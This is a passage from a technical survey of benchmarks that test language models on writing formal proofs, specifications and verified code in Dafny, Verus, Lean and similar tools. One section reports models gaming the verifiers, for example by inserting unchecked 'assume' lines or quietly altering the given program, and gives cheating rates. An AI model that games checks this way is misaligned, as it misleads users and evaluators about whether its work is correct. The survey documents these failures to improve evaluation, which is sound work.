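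The reference program also determines which reading of an ambiguous description is scored as correct. One EvalPlus task is to remove duplicates from a list, and the description does not say whether to keep one copy of a repeated number. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. The reference solution removes every copy, so the postcondition that keeps one is scored as incorrect. The other is scored as correct, but it requires only that every number in the output occurs once in the input, so a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

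## Filling in proofs: from short Dafny and Verus programs to real projects

To test whether a model can write a proof for a given program and specification, researchers take programs that people have already verified and delete the proof annotations, or the proof of one lemma. The model has to write a replacement that the verifier accepts, but the replacement need not resemble the original.

### Five missing lines

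*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Verus, a verifier for Rust, and gives the example of a function that counts the digits in a text. In the simplified version below, the lines marked with a plus sign are the proof, and the model receives the program without them.

```
  fn count_digits(text) -> (ret)
      ensures ret == digits(text)
  {
      count = 0;  i = 0;
      while i < len(text)
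+         invariant i <= len(text)
+         invariant count <= i
+         invariant count == digits(text[0..i])
      {
          if text[i] is a digit { count = count + 1; }
          i = i + 1;
+         assert text[0..i-1] == drop_last(text[0..i]);
      }
+     assert text[0..i] == text;
      return count;
  }
```

Here text[0..i] means the first i characters of the text. The specification defines "digits" recursively. An empty text has none, and any other text has as many as the text without its last character, plus one if that character is a digit.

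The second invariant is needed because a Rust integer has a maximum value. Together with the first, it shows that count never exceeds the length of the text, so count cannot overflow. The third invariant links count to the specification.

Verus needs the two assertions, although they look pointless to a human reader. Suppose the text is "a7b" and the loop has just handled the 7, so i is 2. digits("a7") is defined in terms of "a7" without its last character, while the invariant from the previous pass concerns the first character of the text. Both are "a", but Verus does not use that fact on its own, because it leaves many facts about sequences switched off to keep the solver fast. Writing the equation as an assertion makes the solver prove it and use it. The second assertion does the same for the whole text after the loop ends.

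The task therefore includes finding loop invariants, but it also requires hints that depend on the quirks of one verifier.

### DafnyBench: from 68% to 89%

In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) collected 782 Dafny programs totaling about 53,000 lines. They took 556 from GitHub, 62 from a set of textbook programs, and 164 from a set that GPT-4 had translated from Python. They deleted every assertion and loop invariant without marking the gaps. Each model had up to ten attempts per program and saw Dafny's error message after a failure.

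Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, repeated the test with newer models and the original prompts.

| System | Year | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny without a model | 2024 | 26.9% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 2024 | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 59.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 85.2% |
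| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 89.2% |
| At least one of the models in the 2025 test | 2025 | 96.8% |

Dafny can verify more than a quarter of the programs with no hints (first row), so a model gets credit for those if it leaves them unchanged. If Claude 3 Opus broke none of them, it solved about 56% of the programs that needed hints. CodeLlama solved almost none of these. Loughridge and colleagues found that it sometimes copied or slightly changed programs that already verified, but failed to add hints to the others.

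The best single model's score rose from 68% to 89%. Bursuc and colleagues summarise the progress as a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% pools the results of several models, so a user would have to run all of them to reach it.

Error messages helped less than one might expect. In 2024, the best models solved about 54% of the programs at the first attempt and about 65% after five, with little gain after that. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that the models made poor use of the messages or found the task itself too hard. Some of the 11-point gain may also be due to chance on repeated attempts, because the experiment did not test models that retried without seeing the messages.

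Success fell as programs became longer and as the amount of deleted text grew. The average program has 1,916 characters, including 261 characters of hints, but the longest set of hints has 6,019 characters. The two trends probably have much the same cause, since longer programs usually have more to prove and more interdependent variables.

According to *DafnyPro*, some failures are unavoidable because several of the suite's stripped programs do not compile, and a model that may only add annotations cannot fix them. Repairing 70 programs raised the scores of two Claude models by 10% to 11%. With DafnyPro's own prompting method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 86.2%, close to the score of the much newer Opus 4.1 with the original prompts.

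Memorization could push scores in the other direction. The GitHub programs were public before the end of 2023, along with the annotations that serve as the answers. The public files for the short C loops of Code2Inv, by contrast, contained only the problems.

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) reports solving 88 of DafnyBench's 100 hardest tasks. The result does not cover the other 682, but if they are easier, as "hardest" implies, DafnyBench has little room left to distinguish new systems.

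### VerusBench and AutoVerus

Yang and colleagues built VerusBench, a set of 150 small Rust programs with specifications, mostly by translating programs from three older collections. At the time, fewer than ten projects on GitHub used Verus, so models had seen few examples of its proofs.

AutoVerus imitates how experts work. It first prompts a language model to draft loop invariants, then to look for common mistakes and omissions, such as a missing bound. In the last phase, Verus checks the draft, and the model repairs errors using about ten specialised prompts, each for one type of error. AutoVerus also tries to merge the good parts of several failed proofs, much as LaM4Inv recombines parts of failed invariants.

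With GPT-4o, AutoVerus proved 137 of the 150 programs (91%), more than half of them within 30 seconds or three calls to the model. When prompted directly, GPT-4o proved 67 (45%), even though it had more time and more calls, and its prompt included the solutions to four difficult tasks.

Zhong and Si (2025), in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, improved the direct approach by searching for solved programs similar to the task and putting up to three into the prompt. On 139 of the tasks, with five answers each, GPT-4o's score rose from 25 to 84. But the search covered VerusBench itself, which contains programs with identical loop structures, so some of the gain may come from close variants of the task, as in Akhond and colleagues' experiment with loop invariants.

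By May 2026, general coding agents no longer needed either method. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each proved 148 of the 150 programs, and that the paper's own system proved 149.

### What changes in a real project

In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) compare VerusBench with 849 tasks they extracted from eight real systems, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage software. The figures are averages per task, and people wrote the proofs.

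| | VerusBench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Lines of proof that are loop invariants | 7 | 1 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| Total lines | 52 | 954 |

Loop invariants make up nearly two thirds of the proof lines in VerusBench but less than 2% in the real systems, where most functions contain no loop. A model could therefore solve every problem in Code2Inv and still have learned little of what the real systems' proofs require.

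A function in an operating system uses data types, definitions and lemmas from other files in the project, and its proof may depend on any of them. Developers deliberately hide some definitions so that other modules must rely on lemmas about them.

The person or model writing the proof also has to decide which existing lemmas to use and which new ones to add. In VerusBench, almost every proof fits inside the function being verified. In a large system, developers split long proofs into lemmas, and deciding where to split them is often the hard part.

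Real projects also need richer logic. One function in a verified page table takes a number w between 32 and 52, shifts 1 left by w bits and subtracts 1. To prove that the result is below 2⁵², the developers told Verus to use a special solver for bit operations. About 17% of the VeruSAGE tasks use that solver, compared with none in VerusBench. Some projects need separation logic, as the linked lists in LIG-MM did. Others need temporal logic to state that something will eventually happen, such as a controller bringing a group of servers into the requested state.

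### RVBench: working inside the repository

Zhong and Si left the tasks in their original repositories. Their suite, RVBench, has 755 tasks from four Verus projects:

- VeriSMo, a security module for confidential virtual machines, with 383 tasks
- Vest, a library for reading and writing binary data, with 214
- IronKV, a distributed key-value store, with 129
- Anvil, a framework for controllers that manage server clusters, with 29

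A task in the benchmark counts as complex if the human proof uses other proof functions, and simple if it needs only the project's definitions. Of the 755 tasks, 673 are complex. The surrounding proofs stay in place, so the model has to prove only one function at a time.

GPT-4o received at most four calls per task. Adding up the results for the four projects gives these totals:

| GPT-4o with | Simple tasks (82) | Complex tasks (673) | All (755) |
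|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of failed proofs | 17 (21%) | 94 (14%) | 111 (15%) |
| Repair, plus retrieved examples and definitions | 34 (41%) | 119 (18%) | 153 (20%) |

Retrieval doubled the score on simple tasks but helped much less on complex ones. For VeriSMo's complex tasks, the count was 52 with or without retrieval.

To test whether the search had missed the right lemmas, Zhong and Si gave GPT-4o the lemmas that each human proof in IronKV used. It solved 22 of the 129 tasks, compared with 27 using the ordinary search and 21 with no retrieval. The differences are small, but they suggest that the names and statements of the right lemmas were not enough for GPT-4o, which also had to work out how to apply them.

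### VeruSAGE-Bench: running the verifier again and again

For VeruSAGE-Bench, Yang and colleagues collected everything a function depends on into a single file, so the model doesn't have to search a repository. They deleted all proofs in the file but kept the statements of the helper lemmas, which the model may use without proving them.

The study tested two kinds of agent. One was a general coding agent that could run Verus and read its standard library at any time. The other was an extension of AutoVerus that prescribed each step and stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

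| Model | Free coding agent | Step-by-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | – |

The step-by-step agent helped the weaker models, which made many syntax errors, but it held back the stronger ones. On one task in the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 used ten of the prescribed steps and ran out of time. Without the prescribed steps, it added 53 lines to a 52-line file and had a proof after three tries and two and a half minutes.

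RVBench and VeruSAGE-Bench both include tasks from IronKV, although the selections differ. GPT-4o solved 21% of the IronKV tasks in RVBench, and Opus 4.5 solved 96% of those in VeruSAGE-Bench. The difference is partly due to better models and partly due to letting them run the verifier without a fixed limit. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on its first attempt for only 3% of the tasks. It reached 81% by reading Verus's errors and trying again, about ten times per task on average.

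Memorization explains little of the models' success. Opus 4.5 solved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, a system that was not public when the tests began. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also had a median overlap of only 6.5% of lines with the human ones.

Atmosphere was still unfinished, so Yang and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 some proofs that nobody had completed. It completed 33 of 35. Five of the lemmas were wrong as written. One stated that the first element of any non-empty sequence does not appear again in the rest of the sequence, which is false for [1, 1]. After several failed proofs, the model found the mistake and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The developers confirmed all five corrections.

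### Taking the lemmas away

The helper lemmas in VeruSAGE-Bench contain much of the human insight, since each one shows where an expert chose to divide the proof. Yang and colleagues deleted the lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them to make a second version of those tasks. Without them, Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, while Opus 4.5's fell only from 92% to 87%. But Opus cost an average of $52 per task on this version, compared with about $14 across the normal suite.

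Anvil's controller code was much harder than the average project. Opus solved 41% of its tasks without lemmas, at $96 each. The human proofs there often establish a stronger property than the one required, because the required property alone can hold before a step of the system and fail after it. These stronger properties concern a whole system, and each task has about 2,000 lines of specification.

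*SeVerus* (Ferreira, 2026) tests agents on proofs from which lemmas have been removed. For each function to verify, a program removes the surrounding proof material step by step, creating a sequence of increasingly difficult levels. Six Verus projects yielded 819 sequences with 10,095 levels in total. In a sample of 60 sequences, the strongest agent solved the final, hardest level of 52 at least once, but it solved only 35% of the levels reliably and failed mostly in the longer sequences. GPT-6 Sol, one of the models tested, rarely recreated the deleted lemmas in its successful proofs and usually divided the problem differently.

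### Single lemmas in interactive provers

In Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a benchmark can remove the proof of one lemma and leave everything else in place. An early benchmark of this kind for programs is *miniCodeProps* (2024), which has 201 statements about short functions, translated by hand from Haskell into Lean. They cover general properties of data structures and functions (110 statements), termination (28) and sorting (63, the hardest group). *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* now reports 100 out of 100 on the sorting group, which is puzzling because miniCodeProps lists only 63 sorting statements. Either way, the suite is now mainly of historical interest.

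Larger collections come from seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof in Isabelle. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters proved 341 of 660 selected theorems (52%). In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a model of the same size combined with conventional proof tools proved 77.6% of a different selection, but only about 20% of the 393 theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines. An overall score on seL4 thus depends heavily on how many short lemmas the selection contains.

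### NTP4VC: proving the verification conditions directly

An assertion in Dafny or Verus breaks a hard verification condition into easier ones. A strong enough prover could prove the hard condition directly. Xu, Luan and colleagues test this with a suite called NTP4VC in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026).

Half of the benchmark's 600 conditions come from algorithms, data structures and competition problems in Why3, a verification tool with its own programming language. The other half come from C code that developers had verified with Frama-C, including part of the Linux scheduler and the memory allocator of Contiki, an operating system for small devices. About 800 handwritten rules per prover translate the conditions into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

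Because these projects had already passed verification, conventional provers could prove nearly all the original conditions. Xu and colleagues made the conditions harder to prove by deleting assertions and lemmas from the programs before generating them. On Why3's own examples, this lowered the success rate of its strongest combination of automatic provers from about 99% to 62%. They then selected the 600 so that this combination could prove only 22% of them.

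The resulting formulas are long. The average condition in NTP4VC has 583 symbols, while the preservation condition for the loop with lo, hi and mid has about 35.

In January 2026, language models did very badly on them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 3% with eight attempts. The best model in Isabelle solved 11% with help from Sledgehammer, a tool that passes a goal to several conventional provers. Sledgehammer alone solved 18%. Many of the failures were basic. More than 24% of the Isabelle proofs had syntax errors, and one Lean model filled over 64% of its proofs with lines that only renamed known facts.

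Two months later, a system in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) proved 66 of 300 conditions from the suite, or 22%. By October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had reported that its system, EasyProver, settled 597 of the suite's 600 conditions, proving 588 and refuting 9.

A refutation is a proof that the condition is false. Xu and colleagues had warned that translation bugs might make some conditions unprovable, and at least nine evidently were. No system could legitimately prove more than 591, so EasyProver left only three conditions neither proved nor refuted.

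### s2n-bignum-bench: proofs about assembly code

*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a cryptographic library from Amazon Web Services. The library's routines for arithmetic on very large numbers are hand-optimised assembly code for ARM and x86 processors. Human experts verified them in HOL Light, an interactive prover with a very small kernel.

The suite has 2,284 theorems. In 859 of them, the model must prove that a routine is correct, which means following the effect of each machine instruction on registers and memory. The others are supporting facts, many much easier to prove. One states that for machine words p and q, "p or not q" equals "not (not p and q)", and two short commands prove it.

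GPT-5.3-Codex proved 4.4% of the theorems at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. It had one attempt at each theorem. Its prompt contained the theorem and one solved example from ordinary algebra, but not the definitions the theorem uses. Rao and colleagues also switched off shell access and web search, so the model could not run HOL Light or look anything up.

This resembles Sonnet 4.5's result on VeruSAGE, where it proved 3% of tasks at the first attempt and 81% after using the verifier's feedback. The low score is therefore weak evidence that assembly code is beyond current models. Rao and colleagues call it an initial baseline, and HOL Light is also much less common than Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* reports that in Lean, EasyProver solved most of NTP4VC and 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is drawn from a university mathematics competition.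 A fair test of the assembly proofs would give a system as strong as EasyProver the definitions and a running prover.

Feedback alone may not be enough at this scale. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a verified Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, with the proofs in Lean. His system could check its work and split goals into smaller ones, but he describes its first results as weak.

### Proofs that assume their conclusion

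A model can satisfy a verifier without proving anything. In the digit-counting example, it could add one line before the return:

```
assume count == digits(text);
```

Verus treats an assumption as true without checking it, so it would accept the function whatever the loop does. The line "assume false" would let Verus prove anything. Developers use assumptions as temporary placeholders while they work on the rest of a proof.

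A model can also change the program it is given. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a loop that sets a sum to zero on the first pass and adds a[i] on every later pass. GPT-4 moved the reset in front of the loop. The new loop also adds a[0], so the program computes a different sum, even though the change looks like a harmless simplification.

Answers that alter the code or the specification can noticeably distort a score. When Zhong and Si ran GPT-4o on VerusBench without retrieved examples, Verus accepted 33 of its answers, but 8 of those had made such changes.

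For Verus, a tool called Lynette compares the syntax of the answer with the original and reports any change to the executable code or the specification. The check also has to reject "assume", "admit" and new lemmas tagged so that Verus accepts them without proof. DafnyBench's original rules protected preconditions and postconditions and banned "assume false" and a switch that turns verification off, but did not require the executable code to stay the same. According to *DafnyPro*, this inflated earlier scores, so it compares the code before and after the model's edits.

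Interactive provers let a checker see which assumptions a proof used. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind its placeholder "sorry". *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* counts a proof only if the theorem is unchanged, the file contains no "sorry" and the benchmark permits every axiom used. For HOL Light, Rao and colleagues compare the prover's list of axioms before and after the proof. A HOL Light proof is program code, so an answer could end the proof early and run other commands. To prevent this, a parser first checks that the answer is a single expression.

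Mechanical checks may accept answers that aren't genuine proofs, so *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses five checks on each Lean proof, two of them to catch such answers.

Giving the model access to the checker also reduces cheating. On VeruSAGE-Bench, where the prompt prohibited cheating, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks without the checker, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When the models could run the checker and fix the problems it reported, all three rates fell below 1.5%. The remaining cases tended to occur when a model could not find a real proof.

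## Tests that ask for specification, code and proof together

Proof-filling tests give the model a program and a specification that people have already checked. Deng and colleagues argue that these tests, and the invariant tests before them, leave out too much of the work. They cite LaM4Inv's 97.8% on short loops as an example. In their own suite, VerifyThisBench, the model starts from a plain-language description and must write the specification, the code and the proof. The best model they tested passed fewer than one task in ten.

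### 154 tasks from a contest for people

VerifyThis is an annual contest in which people have 90 minutes per challenge to specify a problem, program a solution and prove it correct. Past challenges include sorting algorithms, sparse matrix multiplication and binary decision diagrams. Deng and colleagues collected 41 challenges from 2011 to 2024 and divided them into 154 tasks. Some tasks ask for an algorithm, often with pseudocode as a guide, and others ask for a proof of some property. Tasks within a challenge build on each other, so the model's last answer to one task goes into the prompt for the next.

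Nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted every task with each of seven tools: Dafny, Verus, Frama-C, Why3, VerCors, VeriFast and CBMC. This gave each model 1,078 combinations of task and tool. A model had five attempts at each combination, the last four with feedback, and the tool had one minute to check each answer.

An answer passed if the tool reported no errors. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% at the first attempt and 9.37% after feedback. Most failures were compilation errors. Claude was one of the better models at avoiding these, but only about a quarter of its first attempts compiled.

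Since the model also writes the specification, it can pass by proving something trivial. Deng and colleagues therefore had each model check whether its own passing answers matched the task description. On average, the models labelled 43% of them as matching. Multiplying each model's pass rate by its share of matching answers, then averaging across models, gives about 2.6% of tasks solved as intended.

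The figure for o3-mini is much higher because it approved 82% of its passing answers. But Deng and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found that most models' assessments of their own answers were reliable, except those of o3-mini, which had the best pass rate.

### How much of the gap comes from harder programs

The scores of 97.8% and 9.37% come from tests that differ in nearly every way. LaM4Inv used a solver and a model checker to filter and recombine its guesses, and it could make up to 50 proposals for a loop over a few integers. The models in VerifyThisBench had five attempts, no such help, and much longer problems in the notation of seven tools. Any of these differences could lower a score even if the model only had to supply an invariant.

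Deng and colleagues also built an easier variant, VerifyThisBenchXS, which can help separate some of these causes. Its 481 tasks are human solutions to the contest problems with one part removed. Some tasks omit the whole part, while others keep a piece of it or include an example. The table gives averages over the nine models, with the first two rows calculated from the published scores for each model and tool.

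| What the model must write | What it receives | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, code and proof | A description | 1.86% | 6.36% |
| The same, without CBMC and Verus | A description | 0.98% | 3.65% |
| Code and proof | The specification | 0.57% | 9.34% |
| Specification | The code and its proof | 1.76% | 9.52% |
| Proof | The specification and the code | 0.99% | 6.30% |

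The models restored the missing proof in 6.30% of the tasks when given a human-written specification and code, and passed 6.36% when they had to write all three. If having to write the specification and code too were the main reason for the low end-to-end scores, the proof-only score should be much closer to 97.8%. Hard programs and unfamiliar tools probably explain most of the gap.

The two rates are not directly comparable, however. The easier variant omits CBMC and Verus, the two tools with the highest pass rates on whole tasks, because no human solutions were available for them. These two tools account for 72 of o3-mini's 101 passes. CBMC is also a bounded model checker, so it needs no invariants. On the five tools that both suites share, the whole-task average drops to 3.65%, so restoring a proof was somewhat easier than completing a whole task.

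Weak specifications distort the comparison in the same direction. A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy, while the human specification in a proof-only task is fixed. Corrected for these distortions, producing the specification, code and proof together might be two or three times as hard as restoring the proof. That added difficulty is real but small compared with the drop from 97.8% to 6.30%, even though the two tests behind that drop require much the same ingredient.

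Deng and colleagues make a similar comparison but use a wrong number. They suggest that generating entire solutions, which they say models did at an overall rate of 9.34%, may be no harder than generating a loop invariant, at 6.3%. In their own breakdown, 9.34% is the rate for tasks that supply the specification. The correct average is 6.36%, almost equal to the loop invariant rate, so the comparison supports only the more cautious claim that the two tasks may be about equally hard.

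Their criticism of the 97.8% figure still holds, because a score on short integer loops predicts little about contest problems. But their data don't show that testing specification, code or proof alone is misleading in general, since a proof-only test on the contest programs would have roughly predicted how these models would do on the whole tasks.

### VERINA: a full suite with proof-only scores

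Several later suites also test every step from description to proof. According to a comparison in *P³* (2026), VERINA and CLEVER both require a specification, code and a proof in Lean, but VERINA's tasks were written by hand, while CLEVER's were adapted from HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems.

VERINA's best-known scores measure only proof writing. Each of its 189 tasks comes with a reference specification and reference code, so a system can take both as given and write only the proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* traces progress on these proofs. When VERINA appeared in 2025, the best model proved 4.9% of the tasks. Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks a goal into lemmas, later proved 68.8%. A system from Harmonic proved 160 tasks and refuted 23 more, and in October 2026 EasyProver settled all 189 by proof or refutation. A refutation shows that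 the reference code doesn't meet the reference specification, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Not every approach gained this much. The goal-splitting system that Tan built solved 7 of 42 VERINA tasks that had previously resisted.

VERINA can test specification, code and proof, but EasyProver's result does not depend on a model understanding a task description or choosing a specification. A headline such as "100% on VERINA" therefore describes a score on only part of what the benchmark can test.

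### CLEVER: from 1 to 59 of 161

To solve a task in CLEVER, a model must write a Lean specification from the task's description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, which allowed ten minutes per attempt, no system completed all of these steps for more than one of the 161 tasks.

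Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with three coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents solved up to 59 tasks (37%) by CLEVER's own standard.

The equivalence check kept the score this low. Suppose a description asks for the largest number in a list and doesn't mention empty lists. One specification might require 0 for an empty list, and another might leave the result open. Both are reasonable, but they are not equivalent, so a model that chooses differently from the reference fails. With a guided prompt, Opus wrote specifications that were a valid reading of the description for 157 tasks, but it could prove only 56 of them equivalent to the reference. When it could write up to four versions for each of 105 failed tasks, it found a match for only 11.

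Errors in the reference specifications are a bigger problem than differences of interpretation. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. A correct specification can't be equivalent to a wrong one, so these errors limit the score a model can reach, as false entries in Daikon's lists did.

The agents' end-to-end success rates ranged from 75.2% to 96.2% on the tasks with sound reference material. This measure is less strict than CLEVER's own, because it counts a specification as valid if the agent tried to compare it with the reference and found no fault. Sosso and colleagues checked these judgements by inspecting the results of the best agent, Claude. Even if some of the judgements were too generous, these short problems no longer seem hard for coding agents to solve end to end.

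EasyProver settled 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that could be translated into a newer version of Lean. This score, like its score on VERINA, covers only the proof.

### The vericoding benchmark: code and proof for a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues called a task between the two extremes "vericoding": the model is given a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications across Dafny, Verus and Lean. In 2025, they reported that off-the-shelf models had success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

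Success rates depend on the source of the problems as much as on the language. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the original results for three groups of Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The rate was 44.2% for tasks from a collection of verified programs, 25.4% for VERINA's tasks and 12.9% for tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers.

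Better use of the verifier raises these scores without a better model. On a pilot set from the benchmark, Tan's system solved 69.2% of the Lean tasks, compared with 46.2% for the same model with simple rounds of repair.

A high vericoding score is better evidence of end-to-end ability than a proof-only score, because the model has to find an algorithm and can choose one that is easy to verify. The specification is fixed, so the model can't weaken it to make the goal easier, though it may have been weak to begin with. The model also doesn't have to work out what the user wanted, because the specification is given.

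### VeriContest: whether the parts predict the whole

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested all the steps separately and together on the same problems, which VerifyThisBench could do only roughly. Its 1,006 programming puzzles come from the websites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each has a description, a specification that experts have reviewed, a Rust program that passed the website's own tests, and a proof in Verus.

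An end-to-end answer must pass three checks. The program must give the right output on every test, Verus must accept the proof against the model's own specification, and that specification must match the reference. For preconditions, a model tries to prove that the two versions are equivalent, and Verus checks the proof. For postconditions, a tool turns the formula into a program where it can and tests it on correct and wrong outputs. People compare the remaining cases by hand.

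Each model had one attempt at each task. If the three steps succeeded or failed independently, the end-to-end score would be the product of the separate scores. The table includes this product for the four strongest models.

| Model | Code from a description | Specification | Proof, with specification and code supplied | Product of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
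| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

The products come within about one percentage point of the true scores. The true score is higher than the product for three of these models and for all six weaker ones. This makes sense because a puzzle that is easy to specify is often easy to prove too.

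So the separate scores reflected end-to-end ability here, as long as one had all of them for the same problems under the same conditions. Any one score alone would have been badly misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% for code, which is close to LaM4Inv's 97.8% for invariants, but it scored below 7% end to end.

Harder puzzles mainly lowered the proof scores. GPT-5.5's code score stayed above 95% at every level of difficulty. On the Codeforces puzzles, its proof score fell from 30.4% in the easiest group to 3.7% in the hardest, and its end-to-end score fell from 8.9% to 1.9%.

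### What happens when the proof step stops failing

Xie and colleagues call proof generation the major bottleneck, but their main scores come from one attempt per puzzle, without feedback from Verus. They also let the models try again on a sample of 200 puzzles. GPT-5.5's proof score on this sample rose from 10.5% to 20.5% with ten independent attempts, and to 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair, in which the model saw its failed proof and the error messages.

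By October 2026, a newer model had nearly removed this bottleneck. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 puzzles with the longest human-checked proofs, which add 527 to 1,777 lines each. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

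The same team moved the whole suite to Lean, where no proofs of these theorems existed. A translator or an agent restated each specification, and other software converted the Rust program into a Lean function. The system then generated a theorem for each specification, stating roughly that the program returns a result satisfying the postcondition for every allowed input. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 puzzles then in the suite. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% of the proofs passed the first official check.

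These conditions were generous because the agents could run Lean as often as they liked between official checks and look at proofs already accepted for other puzzles. Still, much cheaper models could prove most of the theorems. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna, a small model, proved 1,146 of them, and the remaining 179 went to Opus.

Serbanuta and colleagues did not test whether Opus 5.5 could write the specifications, so this is not an end-to-end score. GPT-5.5's scores give a rough estimate of how much that step matters. Even if its proofs always succeeded, its scores for specification and code would limit it to about 56% of the puzzles, with specification as the main bottleneck.

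VeriContest also leaves out the puzzles hardest to prove. Its developers attempted 1,360 and dropped 354 because neither an agent nor an expert could finish a proof within about 40 minutes. Every puzzle in the suite is therefore known to have a proof of manageable size.

Without this selection, even a strong prover fails more often. The EasyProver paper introduces AEGIS, a test built from LeetCode puzzles, with Rust programs translated into Lean and specifications written by an AI agent. EasyProver had 30 minutes per statement and proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with rates of 66.7% for easy puzzles and 37.6% for hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since nobody had proved them beforehand, and Opus 5.5 had three hours per theorem on VeriContest. The two results therefore can't be used to rank the two systems, but they do suggest that the perfect score on VeriContest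 depends partly on which puzzles are in it.

### VeriCodeBench: the same programs with and without a supplied specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the criticism by comparing a model that receives a specification with the same model writing its own. It uses VeriCodeBench, a suite of 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a function's description and header, writes a specification, and then writes code that must verify against it.

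People listed what each specification must cover. An SMT solver checks whether the model's postconditions imply every required guarantee. For preconditions it checks the opposite direction, so that a model can't make its work easier by excluding valid inputs. For example, if the description allows x ≥ 0, the precondition x > 0 fails because it excludes 0. A problem counts as solved only if the specification covers everything on the list and the code verifies.

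These results are for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four models in the main comparison. It used the same team's CodeNova procedure, which first lists the requirements and later uses the verifier's messages to repair the code.

| Outcome | C | Java | Rust | Python | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied specification: the code verifies | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 391 (97.8%) |
| Own specification: the code verifies | 77 | 97 | 97 | 90 | 361 (90.3%) |
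| Own specification: the code verifies and the specification is complete | 31 | 73 | 73 | 85 | 262 (65.5%) |

The score with a supplied specification is again 97.8%, by coincidence. It fell to 65.5% when the model had to write the specification too. This supports Deng and colleagues' point better than their own comparison does, because the model, problems, procedure and verifiers stay the same. It also gives a more realistic idea of the size of the effect. The model lost about a third of its successes when it had to write the specification, a much smaller drop than the fall to 9.37% on the contest problems.

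The loss was largest in C, where 77 programs verified but only 31 had a complete specification. A specification in C has to state which pointers are valid and which parts of memory the function may change, and these are easy to leave out. The scoring may also be too harsh in places, since a specification that the checker can't parse gets no credit.

Without CodeNova, 71% of the programs across all four models passed verification, and 44% also had a complete specification. With CodeNova, these figures rose to 76% and 49%. Repairing the code helps only if the specification is already complete. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number of solved problems only from 8 to 11.

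A more complete specification can also make the rest of the task harder. When Kimi-K2.7-Code listed the requirements before specifying its Rust functions, the average share of requirements covered rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Qian and colleagues suggest that the stricter specifications were harder to satisfy, though some may have been needlessly complicated. Either way, the steps affect each other, so multiplying their separate scores won't estimate the combined result as well for every suite as it did for VeriContest.

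### CodeWalk: success falls quickly as functions are joined

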